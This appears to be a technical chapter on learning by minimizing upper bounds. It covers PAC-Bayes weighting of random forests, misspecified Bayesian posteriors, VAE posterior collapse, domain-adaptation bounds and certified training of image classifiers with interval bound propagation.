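Weights chosen with the second-order bound did almost no harm. They lowered the test error on five datasets and raised it on eleven, by at most about 5% of its original value. This is a good reason to choose weights with the second-order bound, although equal weights did about as well and required no optimization.

For the equally weighted forests, the first-order bound was tighter on 11 of the 17 datasets, the second-order bound was tighter on five, and both were vacuous on the remaining one. One reason the second-order bound was often looser is that it needs an estimate of how often two trees err together, which can only come from examples left out of both trees' training. On MNIST, each pair of trees had about 7,300 such examples. So on most of these datasets, the first-order bound gave the tighter guarantee even though it was worse for choosing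 the weights.

Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, improved the second-order bound by adding an adjustable number μ:

$$L(\text{vote})\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[(Z-\mu)^2]}{(0.5-\mu)^2}\qquad\text{for any }\mu<0.5.$$

Setting μ to zero gives the earlier bound. For the trio, setting it to 1/3 gives a bound of zero, because Z never varies.

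| | Trio with equal weights | Fourth classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 0 | 0.20 |
| First-order bound | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Second-order bound | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Bound with the best μ | 0 | 0.64 |

These figures assume that the error rates are known exactly. With real data, Wu and colleagues had to estimate them. One version of their bound then often led to more accurate forests than the 2020 bound, although its guarantees were consistently looser.

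They also combined five kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which varied much more in accuracy than the trees in a forest. The first-order bound did better than equal weights on some datasets and worse on others. Its results were almost identical to picking the single best classifier, which can be a sensible choice when the other members are poor. The second-order bounds beat equal weights almost every time.

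The 2020 bound now appears in a textbook. In *Machine Learning*, Seldin (2026) proves both the first- and second-order bounds and compares a majority vote to a consultation of medical experts, which tends to be more accurate than the best of them.

### Bayesian posteriors when every model is wrong

Bayesian learning starts with a prior π over a model's parameters θ. It multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting of θ gives to the training data D, then rescales the product to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. A Bayesian forecast averages the forecasts from all settings of θ, weighted by the posterior.

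Masegosa builds on a 2016 result by Pascal Germain and colleagues, who showed that this posterior also minimizes a PAC-Bayes bound on the average log loss. For a distribution ρ over the parameters and n training examples, the part of the bound that depends on ρ is the average training loss plus KL(ρ‖π)/n. Multiplying by n and collecting the logarithms gives

$$n\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat L(\theta)]+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\rho\!\left[\ln\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)\,p(D|\theta)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho\,\|\,p(\theta|D)\big)-\ln p(D).$$

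The last term is the same for every ρ, and the divergence before it is zero only when ρ is the posterior p(θ|D). The rest of the bound includes a quantity that depends on the unknown source of the data, so nobody can compute a certificate from the bound. That quantity doesn't depend on ρ either, so it doesn't affect which ρ minimizes the bound.

The average log loss is in turn an upper bound on the loss of the averaged forecast. This is *Jensen's inequality* for the convex function −ln:

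$$-\ln \mathbb{E}_\rho[p(x|\theta)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\rho[-\ln p(x|\theta)].$$

The two sides are equal only if all the models with nonzero weight give x the same probability. The gap grows as the models disagree more, so minimizing the right side discourages the disagreement that makes averaging useful. In the coin example, this gap led to the 20% forecast instead of the correct 50%.

The posterior eventually concentrates on one model. This does no harm if the true source of the data is among the available models, because no average can predict better than the true source. If it is not among them, the model class is *misspecified*, and concentrating on one model can lose the benefit of averaging.

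Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, give an extreme case. The data come from two well-separated bell curves, but each model is a single, narrower bell curve, and only its centre can move. A suitable average of these narrower curves matches the true distribution exactly. From five data points, Bayesian learning produced a forecast that diverged from the truth by 9.6 bits. With unlimited data, minimizing the average loss gives a divergence of 10.0 bits, because it puts all the weight on one curve centred between the two clusters, where there is little data.

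Their repair draws m settings of the parameters and takes the logarithm after averaging the probabilities, instead of before:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\sim\rho}\Big[-\ln\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p(x|\theta_j)\Big].$$

With m = 1, the new expression is the old average loss. Increasing m never raises it, and it approaches the loss of the averaged forecast as m grows. In the coin example, minimizing it with m = 2 puts about 30% of the weight on the 90% model and 70% on the 20% model, which gives a forecast of 41%. The regret falls from 0.22 to 0.02.

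Morningstar and colleagues compared three objectives on small neural networks whose assumptions were deliberately wrong. One was the usual Bayesian bound. Another, a bound from Masegosa's paper, rewards disagreement between models by subtracting a term for the variance of their predictions. The table gives each forecast's divergence from the truth, so lower is better.

| What the model gets wrong | Bayesian bound | Variance bound | Multi-sample bound |
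|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes too little noise | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Assumes constant noise when it varies | 20.3 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| Assumes one cluster of outcomes when there are two | 14.2 | 11.6 | 0.15 |

A more flexible distribution over the parameters did not improve the results from the Bayesian bound. In the two-cluster task, the divergence with the Bayesian bound stayed at 14.2, while the multi-sample bound reached 0.63. The poor result therefore came from the bound, not from the family of distributions available in training.

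On more realistic tasks the gains were smaller and less regular. Morningstar and colleagues trained networks to predict the bottom half of an image from the top half. Predictions improved quickly as m increased, then levelled off or got worse when m approached the number of images in each training batch. They suggest that the gradients became noisier or that the part of the bound that training ignores grew. In Masegosa's tests on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the variance bounds generally did better than the usual one, but none of the variational methods did better than a single network in CIFAR-10 classification.

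Whether using the usual posterior is a mistake depends on the purpose. Morningstar and colleagues recall that Pierre-Simon Laplace used an early Bayesian model to infer whether more boys than girls are born. He wanted to know the parameter itself, so a posterior that concentrates on one value suited him. In a neural network, the true values of individual weights are not of interest, so the quality of the predictions matters more.

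### Variational autoencoders

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) generates data by drawing hidden numbers z from a simple prior p(z) and passing them through a *generative network* with parameters θ, which turns them into an output x, such as an image. Training should make the real images probable, but the probability of an image is an integral over every z that could have produced it, which is usually impossible to compute.

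A second network, the *inference network*, takes an image and returns a distribution q(z|x) over the hidden numbers that probably produced it. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral, then applying Jensen's inequality, gives

$$\ln p_\theta(x)=\ln \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right].$$

The right side is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Its negative is an upper bound on the log loss, so maximizing the ELBO is another case of minimizing an upper bound. Two ways of rewriting it are useful:

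$$\text{ELBO}=\ln p_\theta(x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p_\theta(x|z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

In the first version, the gap is the divergence of the inference network's output distribution from the true posterior over z. Training can therefore raise the ELBO by making the images more probable or by favouring parameters with a smaller gap, as in Turner and Sahani's time series models.

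The second version has a reconstruction term and a penalty for moving q away from the prior. In *posterior collapse*, q(z|x) ends up nearly equal to the prior for some of the hidden numbers, so those numbers carry almost no information about x.

The penalty is an obvious possible cause of collapse, because it disappears when q ignores the image. The gap also favours collapse. If the generative network ignores z, the true posterior is the prior, which the inference network can match exactly, so the gap is zero. A network that makes good use of z may have a complicated posterior and therefore a large gap. In 2019 Junxian He and colleagues attributed collapse to the optimization instead. They found that the inference network lags behind the generative network early in training, and that updating the inference network more often reduces collapse.

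Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) offered another explanation in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*. They studied linear VAEs, which correspond to a classical statistical method called probabilistic principal component analysis. In these models, the exact likelihood can be computed and already has local maxima where hidden numbers go unused. They proved that the ELBO adds no further spurious maxima.

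A one-dimensional example shows how collapse can happen without any bound. Let x equal wz plus noise, where z has a variance of 1 and the designer has fixed the noise variance at 2. If the data have a variance of only 1, the model's variance, w² + 2, is too large even at w = 0, and any other w makes it larger. The exact likelihood is therefore highest at w = 0, where z has no effect on x, so a tighter bound would not prevent the collapse. If the designer lowers the noise variance to 0.5, the best value of w² is 0.5 and z becomes useful.

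Lucas and colleagues found that their linear analysis also helped predict collapse in deep VAEs with Gaussian noise. Their proof doesn't cover those models, so the ELBO may still contribute to collapse there, especially when the inference network is too simple to match the true posterior. But the assumed noise level is worth checking before anyone replaces the bound.

Replacing it can also backfire. In 2015 Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced a tighter version of the ELBO that draws K samples of z and averages before taking the logarithm:

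$$\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K\sim q}\Big[\ln\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{p_\theta(x,z_k)}{q(z_k|x)}\Big].$$

The bound equals the ordinary ELBO when K = 1 and gets tighter as K increases. Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues showed in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (2018) that a larger K usually helps the generative network but can harm the inference network.

As K grows, the bound approaches the true log probability whatever q is, so changing the inference network affects the bound less. The average gradient for that network shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Training estimates this gradient from random samples, and the noise in the estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as 1/√K, so going from one sample to 100 makes it ten times smaller. For the generative network, the ratio eventually grows as √K, because that network's average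 gradient doesn't vanish.

Rainforth and colleagues checked this on a Gaussian model for which they could calculate the right answer. The inference network's ratio fell at the predicted rate from K = 1 onwards. At large K, an estimated gradient was about as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. The generative network's ratio also fell at first, then rose.

This differs from the random forests, where even perfectly minimizing the first-order bound would give bad weights. Here the tighter bound has an advantage even for the inference network, because its average gradient points in a better direction as K increases, but training has more trouble finding that direction. Rainforth and colleagues proposed three remedies: averaging several bounds that each use fewer samples, mixing the tight bound with the ordinary ELBO, and training the two networks on different bounds. Each could outperform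 training on the tight bound, even when the tight bound was the measure of success.

Later in 2018, George Tucker and colleagues published a different gradient estimator that avoids the loss of signal as K increases. This suggests that much of the harm came from the estimator, not the tighter bound. The multi-sample bound for Bayesian forecasts uses a similar average, but Morningstar and colleagues argue that the earlier 2018 result doesn't apply to it, because they want a good forecast and don't need the distribution over parameters to match the Bayesian posterior.

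### Domain adaptation

Suppose a company has spam labels for one group of users' email and wants a spam filter for another group, whose email is unlabelled. The labelled data are the *source* and the unlabelled data are the *target*. *Domain adaptation* is the problem of using both to train a classifier that works on the target.

In 2007 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that inspired many of the methods. Leaving out a term for the limited number of examples, it states that every classifier h in a class H satisfies

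$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+d+\lambda.$$

ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the error rates on the target and the source. The term d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. Ben-David and colleagues define their divergence as twice this and then halve it in the bound. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any one classifier in H can achieve.

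The proof uses h*, the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can err only where h* errs or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most d more often than on the source, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

A designer can estimate the source error from the labelled data and d from unlabelled data, but estimating λ requires target labels. For a fixed representation of the inputs, λ is the same for every classifier, so ignoring it does no harm. In the mid-2010s, however, researchers began training neural networks to change the representation itself. One part of the network turns inputs into features, and another part, the adversary, is trained to predict from the features whether an input came from the source or the target. Training favours features that make the adversary less accurate and allow a low source error.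 This lowers the first two terms, but λ now depends on the features and can rise.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ rises to its maximum. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 above. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either domain, so λ starts at 0.

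Now let the features add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no adversary can tell them apart. But the source input −0.3 and the target input 1.7 both become 0.7, although the first has label 1 and the second has label 0. The labels conflict in this way at every point, so any label a classifier assigns is right for one domain and wrong for the other. Its source and target error rates therefore always add up to 100%, and a classifier with no source error gets every target input wrong.

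The full bound is still valid. If H consists of classifiers that answer 1 on some interval, the original inputs give d = 1 and λ = 0, while the new features give d = 0 and λ = 1. With no source error, the bound is 1 in both cases, which every classifier satisfies. With the new features, the two terms that training could lower add up to 0 instead of 1, but the hidden term λ rises by the same amount. Without λ, the remaining terms are not an upper bound on the target error, so driving them to zero does not guarantee that the target error is low.

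*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. It traces the problem to features that merge distinct inputs, as happened with −0.3 and 1.7, and proposes a bound that accounts for the lost information. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls λ the *adaptability error* and describes a trade-off between it and d. Simpler features leave fewer possible classifiers. That can lower d, which is a maximum over classifiers, but it can also raise λ, which is a minimum over them.

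A difference in label frequencies is enough to cause errors on the target, even if no label is reversed. Suppose half the source email is spam, but 90% of the target email is. If the features have the same distribution in both, any filter that uses them must flag the same share of each. A filter that is perfect on the source therefore flags half the target email and misses spam that makes up at least 40% of it. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates a theorem from Zhao and colleagues that for any algorithm with perfectly aligned features and no source error, the target error exceeds a lower bound set by how much the label frequencies differ.

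*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* proposes fixing this by reweighting the source examples so that their label frequencies match the target's, and by aligning the features separately for each label. Spam is then matched with spam and ordinary email with ordinary email, which would rule out the harmful features in the example with reversed labels. But the target has no labels, so the method has to infer them, and this requires an assumption about how the two domains are related. Unlabelled data can't confirm that assumption, but a few labelled target examples can expose a bad failure like the one in the reversed example, where the classifier would get all of them wrong.

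## Training neural networks to be easy to verify

Two neural networks can give the same answer to every input and still have very different verification bounds, because a bound that takes little compute depends on the weights as well as on the answers. Certified training looks for weights that give good bounds. The resulting certificates are close to the truth, but on photographs the networks make many more mistakes than ordinary ones, and some are also less robust than networks trained in other ways. In many experiments, training with tighter bounds produced networks with fewer certified inputs, even though tighter bounds should reduce these problems.

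### Interval bound propagation

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) replaces every number in a network with a lower and an upper limit. If a pixel has a value of 0.5 and may change by up to 0.1, its interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6. IBP then computes the intervals one layer at a time.

Most layers multiply the numbers they receive by weights, add up the products and add a constant. The upper limit of such a sum uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. It is convenient to describe the intervals by their midpoints c and their radii r. If W is the table of weights and b the list of constants, the new midpoints and radii are

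$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU layer applies the ReLU to each limit separately, so an interval from −1 to 2 becomes one from 0 to 2. At the end there is an interval for each label's score. The whole calculation carries two numbers per unit instead of one, so it takes only about twice as much work as classifying the picture.

The limits are exact for a single linear layer, as they were for the three-pixel classifier. Errors appear when a later layer combines two quantities that depend on the same input. Take the network relu(x + 1) − relu(x), with x anywhere between −1 and 1. The sum x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second ReLU turns the interval from −1 to 1 into one from 0 to 1. The calculated limits on the difference are then 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

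The true range is 0 to 1. When x is negative, the second term is zero and the output is x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. When x is positive, the output is x + 1 − x = 1. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first term and zero or less in the second. Intervals allow this because they contain no information about which quantities share an input.

The network 1 − relu(1 − relu(x + 1)) computes the same function, and its interval bound is exact. The inner ReLU has an output between 0 and 2, subtracting that from 1 gives −1 to 1, the outer ReLU cuts this to 0 to 1, and the final subtraction gives 0 to 1 again. The design follows a recipe in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023). Training on an interval bound therefore selects both a function and a way of writing it.

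### The verified loss

For a picture with correct label y, let uᵢ be the upper limit on the lead of wrong label i over the correct one. If every uᵢ is negative, no allowed change can put a wrong label ahead, and the picture counts as certified. The *verified loss* puts these limits into the cross-entropy formula:

$$L_{\text{ver}} = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{u_i}\Big).$$

Ordinary cross-entropy has the same form but uses the actual leads instead of the limits. It rises with each lead, and no allowed change can push a lead past its limit, so the verified loss is never below the worst-case cross-entropy. The verified loss can be much higher, because the limits may be loose and because different wrong labels may need different changes to reach their limits, while an attacker must choose a single change.

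Suppose two hidden units both equal x, and a wrong label's lead is 5 times the first minus 4 times the second. The lead equals x, so changing x by ε changes the lead by ε, but the interval radius is (5 + 4)ε = 9ε. Replacing the weights 5 and 4 with 1 and 0 leaves every answer the same and cuts the radius to ε. Ordinary cross-entropy is the same for both settings, but the verified loss is lower for 1 and 0, so certified training moves the weights toward those values.

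This change has no downside, but some functions need opposing terms. For example, a unit that should respond only when x is near zero has to combine a rising part with a falling part. Interval arithmetic adds the uncertainty in both parts, as if x could be on both sides of zero at once.

In practice, developers start with ordinary cross-entropy, then gradually widen the allowed change from zero. Many also keep a share κ of the ordinary loss L throughout, minimizing κL + (1 − κ)L_ver. This sum is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss only if κ is zero. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP achieved better combinations of clean and certified accuracy when training gave the ordinary loss more time and weight than earlier researchers had, so even the best results for "pure" IBP come partly from minimizing something other than a guaranteed bound.

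### How IBP training changes a network

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how much intervals overstate the range of a network's outputs. It defines *tightness* as the width of the narrowest valid interval divided by the width that IBP computes. Tightness is 1 if IBP is exact, and 1/9 for the weights 5 and 4. For ReLU networks, the paper calculates tightness for input changes too small to switch any unit on or off.

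In a network of two linear layers, IBP is exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output affect that output in the same direction. A network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs has 100 combined effects, each of which can in general be positive or negative. If IBP is exact and no weight is zero, only 19 of those signs can be chosen freely, and they determine the rest.

Random starting weights are far from meeting this condition. For two linear layers, expected tightness falls with the square root of the number of hidden units, to about 0.056 for 500 units. It also falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, IBP training increases tightness in linear networks. They also measured the effect in four-layer ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. An allowed change of 2/255 means two of the 255 steps between black and white.

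| Training method | Allowed change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacks | 2/255 | 81.2% | – | 0.001 |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.009 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 |
| On attacks | 8/255 | 69.3% | – | 0.007 |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 26.7% | 0.057 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 |

COLT is a form of certified training that uses no interval bounds, and its accuracy figures come from the original publication. At 2/255, IBP training had clean accuracy 18 points lower than training on attacks, and it certified 9 points fewer images than COLT. A network can therefore be provably robust even if it is not at all suited to interval bounds, provided that the verifier uses a better method. At 8/255, IBP certified more images than COLT, so restricting the weights was worthwhile for certification, though not for clean accuracy.

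With IBP, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks can normally fit their training data better. Tightness rose again beyond seven layers, which suggests that training had to restrict the weights more to keep the intervals from exploding. Extra width helped steadily but only a little. Doubling it raised IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 55.9% to 56.2%.

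### What intervals can and cannot certify

Whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable depends partly on which functions a network can compute while keeping its intervals tight. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region, and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network that matches the function to within the tolerance and whose intervals match the function's true range equally well for every box of inputs. So for any accurate and robust network, there is another that is about as accurate, and intervals can certify it almost as fully as an exact verifier could certify the original. Baader et al. write that if training doesn't find such a network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimizer failed.

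The same three researchers later proved a result that seems to contradict this. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) considered the points −2 and 2, labeled −1, and the point 0, labeled +1. The function 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x), which is 1 minus the distance from zero, has the right sign at all three points, even when the input changes by any amount less than 1. But no ReLU network of any size or design allows intervals to prove that the signs stay right under every such change.

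Such a classifier is positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it must equal zero at both. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network gives two inputs the same output, IBP's range for some smaller interval strictly between them also includes that output. Here that output is zero, so IBP can't prove that the classifier is positive on that interval, although it is. For the function above, if x is within r of zero, each ReLU term lies between 0 and r, so IBP's lower bound is 1 − 2r, which is positive only for r below ½.

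The two theorems are compatible because the later one requires a proof right up to the limit, while the earlier one tolerates a small error. Different weights extend the proof from ½ to 0.99:

$$1-40\,\mathrm{relu}(x-0.98)-40\,\mathrm{relu}(-x-0.98).$$

If x is within 0.99 of zero, each ReLU term is at most 0.01, so the interval's lower limit is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If x is within 0.99 of −2 or 2, one of the terms is at least 0.03, so the upper limit is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Increasing the distance from 0.99 to 0.999 with the same design takes weights of about 400, and no finite weights can increase it to 1.

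Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but it can explain only part of that gap. The failure occurs where regions with different labels come arbitrarily close together, whereas the standard tests use a fixed, small change. Their result for networks with one hidden layer is more relevant because it leaves room between the regions. For example, if such a network outputs exactly 1 or −1 at each of nine points with alternating labels, spaced 2 apart, intervals can't certify it against changes of 0.5, even though neighbouring regions are 1 apart. By the 2019 theorem, intervals can certify a deeper network on the same points.

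Finding that network may be the main difficulty. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the 2019 theorem to most common types of unit in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), but noted that the known constructions grow exponentially with the size of the input domain. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient construction exists, even when starting from a robust network. This result concerns the hardest cases, so it leaves open how well training can do on ordinary photographs.

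### The cost in accuracy

Kaulen and colleagues tested IBP and several related methods on a standard seven-layer network, trying 300 combinations of settings for each method on each task. One method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals inside the network and a tighter method, CROWN, for the final scores. The table shows the settings with the highest certified accuracy among those they tabulated.

| Data and allowed change | IBP: clean | IBP: certified | CROWN-IBP: clean | CROWN-IBP: certified |
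|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5% | 94.0% | 97.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.0% | 35.4% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 32.1% | 21.6% | 30.8% | 22.2% |

On MNIST, IBP loses less than one point of clean accuracy compared with a small ordinary network, which classifies about 99% of the digits correctly. In return, 94% of the digits are provably classified correctly even when every pixel changes by almost a third of the full range. On CIFAR-10, Mirman and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The larger networks behind that record explain part of the difference, but the 18-point difference that Mao and colleagues measured at 2/255 comes from the training method alone. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a network trained with IBP to withstand a change of one brightness step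 classifies only a third of the images correctly.

Progress has nearly stopped for large input changes. In 2019, Baader and colleagues reported that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 32.0%, from an IBP-trained network of the year before with a clean accuracy of 49.5%. No method in Kaulen and colleagues' comparison, which includes methods from 2023 and 2024, exceeds 35.5%. Well-tuned IBP is among the best methods in that comparison when clean accuracy matters most. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on MNIST. *CTBENCH* (2024), an earlier benchmark of certified training, had already found that much of the advantage of recent methods disappears when older ones are tuned as carefully. There has been real improvement for smaller input changes, where MTL-IBP, which mixes the verified loss with the loss under attack, reached certified accuracies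 of 64.5% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 30.7% on Tiny ImageNet.

All these figures are somewhat too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings based on results on the test pictures, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep the comparison fair. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, this time using a fifth of the training pictures to choose settings. The new results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new pictures.

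The proof for each test picture is unaffected, but the share of new pictures that a verifier could certify has to be estimated from the test pictures, and the uniform bound applies to that estimate. With 10,000 test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points for one network tested once and 2.1 points for the best of 300. Improvements of half a point are common in this literature and are well below both margins.

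### Loose bounds and fragile networks

When a verifier fails to certify an image, either the bound is too loose or an attack exists. Three measurements help separate these cases. A fast verifier such as CROWN gives a lower limit on the share of images that are truly robust. A *complete* verifier raises this limit by splitting each problem into smaller ones until the fast bounds settle them or time runs out. Running an attack gives an upper limit.

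Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and reported figures from low-compute verification and from attacks for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. Figures from complete verification are available for published networks trained with the same methods, and the clean accuracies differ by less than half a point.

| Training method | Clean | Cheap verification | Complete verification (similar network) | Under attack |
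|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.4% | 53.2% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.3% | 54.0% | 57.1% | 57.8% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.0% | 50.1% | 63.2% | 68.8% |

Loose bounds can account for at most 4.3 points of the IBP network's missing certificates, the difference between 53.2% and 57.5%. Another 10 points are pictures that the network classifies correctly until an attacker alters them. The network misclassifies the remaining third even without an attack. For MTL-IBP, the fast verifier and the attack are almost 19 points apart, and complete verification closes about 13 of them, so most of this network's missing certificates are due to a weak verifier.

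The IBP network scores higher than the MTL-IBP network under the fast verifier, 53.2% to 50.1%, but lower under complete verification, 56.0% to 63.2%. Complete verification of the MTL-IBP networks for this task took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and gave the same ranking of settings.

At 8/255, a better verifier would help less. The low-compute verifier certified 33.6% of the pictures for the IBP network, and the network classified 36.9% correctly under attack, so a perfect verifier could certify at most 3.3 percentage points more. A large improvement would require a different network.

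### Why tighter relaxations trained worse networks

A *relaxation* replaces the exact set of outputs that a unit or layer can produce with a simpler set that contains it. IBP uses a box. CROWN, which some researchers call DeepPoly, keeps each unit's limits as straight-line functions of the network's input, so that shared inputs can cancel. If a ReLU's input v can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

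$$\lambda v \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(v)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l},\qquad \lambda = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

CROWN sets λ to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the two lines small.

In relu(x + 1) − relu(x), the first ReLU's input is never negative, so CROWN treats it exactly as x + 1. The second ReLU is at most (x + 1)/2, so the difference is at least (x + 1)/2. This gives a lower bound of 0, compared with −1 from IBP. The upper bound is still 2, because u equals −l here and CROWN therefore uses zero as the second ReLU's lower line.

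Using both lower lines at once gives the *triangle relaxation*, which is the tightest possible for one ReLU at a time but can still be loose. For example, the larger of two numbers x and y is y + relu(x − y). If both lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 and IBP gives 2. Baader and colleagues proved in 2023 that no ReLU network for this function has an exact triangle relaxation. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, extended this limit to relaxations that treat several units together, but showed that adding suitable units or splitting the input region removes it for those relaxations.

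CROWN certifies far more inputs than IBP on a network trained in the ordinary way. Jovanović and colleagues measured this on a fixed MNIST network by certifying it against a range of allowed changes and taking the area under the curve. Higher tightness is better in their table, but their scale differs from that of Mao and colleagues. Jovanović and colleagues then trained a network with each relaxation and certified it with the same relaxation, for changes of up to 0.3.

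| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training | Loss has jumps | Highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | No | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | Yes | No |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | Yes | Yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | No | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Yes | Yes |

hBox treats the linear layers exactly and uses boxes for ReLUs that may be on or off. DeepZ resembles CROWN but uses a lower line parallel to the upper one. The table's version of CROWN-IBP uses the same relaxation throughout, whereas developers usually shift it towards plain IBP during training, which often gives better results than either.

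Jovanović and colleagues proved that a perfect optimizer would certify at least as many inputs with a strictly tighter relaxation, but their theorem applies to few of these pairs. It covers hBox and IBP, because every hBox limit is at least as tight as the IBP one. It doesn't cover CROWN and IBP, because CROWN is usually but not always tighter. The theorem also assumes that the optimizer maximizes the certified share directly, whereas real training minimizes the verified loss. Still, with a different, fully connected network, hBox certified 57.0% of inputs and IBP certified 74.0%, and so large a reversal is hard to explain by anything but the search for weights.

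The jumps come from rules like CROWN's choice of λ. With an adjustable constant w, the example becomes relu(x + 1) − relu(x + w). When w is between −1 and 0, CROWN uses zero as the lower line for the second ReLU, and its upper limit for the output is 2. When w is slightly above 0, CROWN uses x + w, the two x's cancel, and the upper limit drops to 1 − w. The true maximum is 1 − w on both sides, so it has no jump. For negative w the limit is constant, so its gradient doesn't show that raising w just above 0 would halve it. In other cases a small step can carry the weights across a jump into a region where the gradient leads towards a worse solution.

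*Sensitivity* describes how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights along a straight line and derived a formula for the output bounds. With IBP, the formula is piecewise linear. With CROWN and DeepZ, the slopes u/(u − l) depend on the weights, so every layer multiplies in more fractions. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the result can be a ratio of polynomials, with degrees of at most 60,000. Functions like this can have many poor local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

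To isolate the effect of tightness, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by adding a margin to every interval before each ReLU layer. Certified accuracy fell from 85.4% with a margin of 0.01 to 80.0% with a margin of 1 and 45.4% with a margin of 3, so a tighter bound helps when its other properties stay the same. They also tested versions whose margin jumped suddenly between zero and 1. These bounds are all tighter than the one with a constant margin of 1, and certified accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps but only 57.0% with very many. They then systematically modified the tighter relaxations, but none of the modified versions beat IBP, because removing one flaw usually made another worse.

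### Smoothing the loss as a test

If jumps and sensitivity hold the tighter relaxations back, removing them should let tighter relaxations outperform looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by replacing the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over nearby settings, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They proved that averaging removes the jumps and makes local minima shallower. Too little smoothing has no effect, while too much can move the minimum away from the best weights for the original loss.

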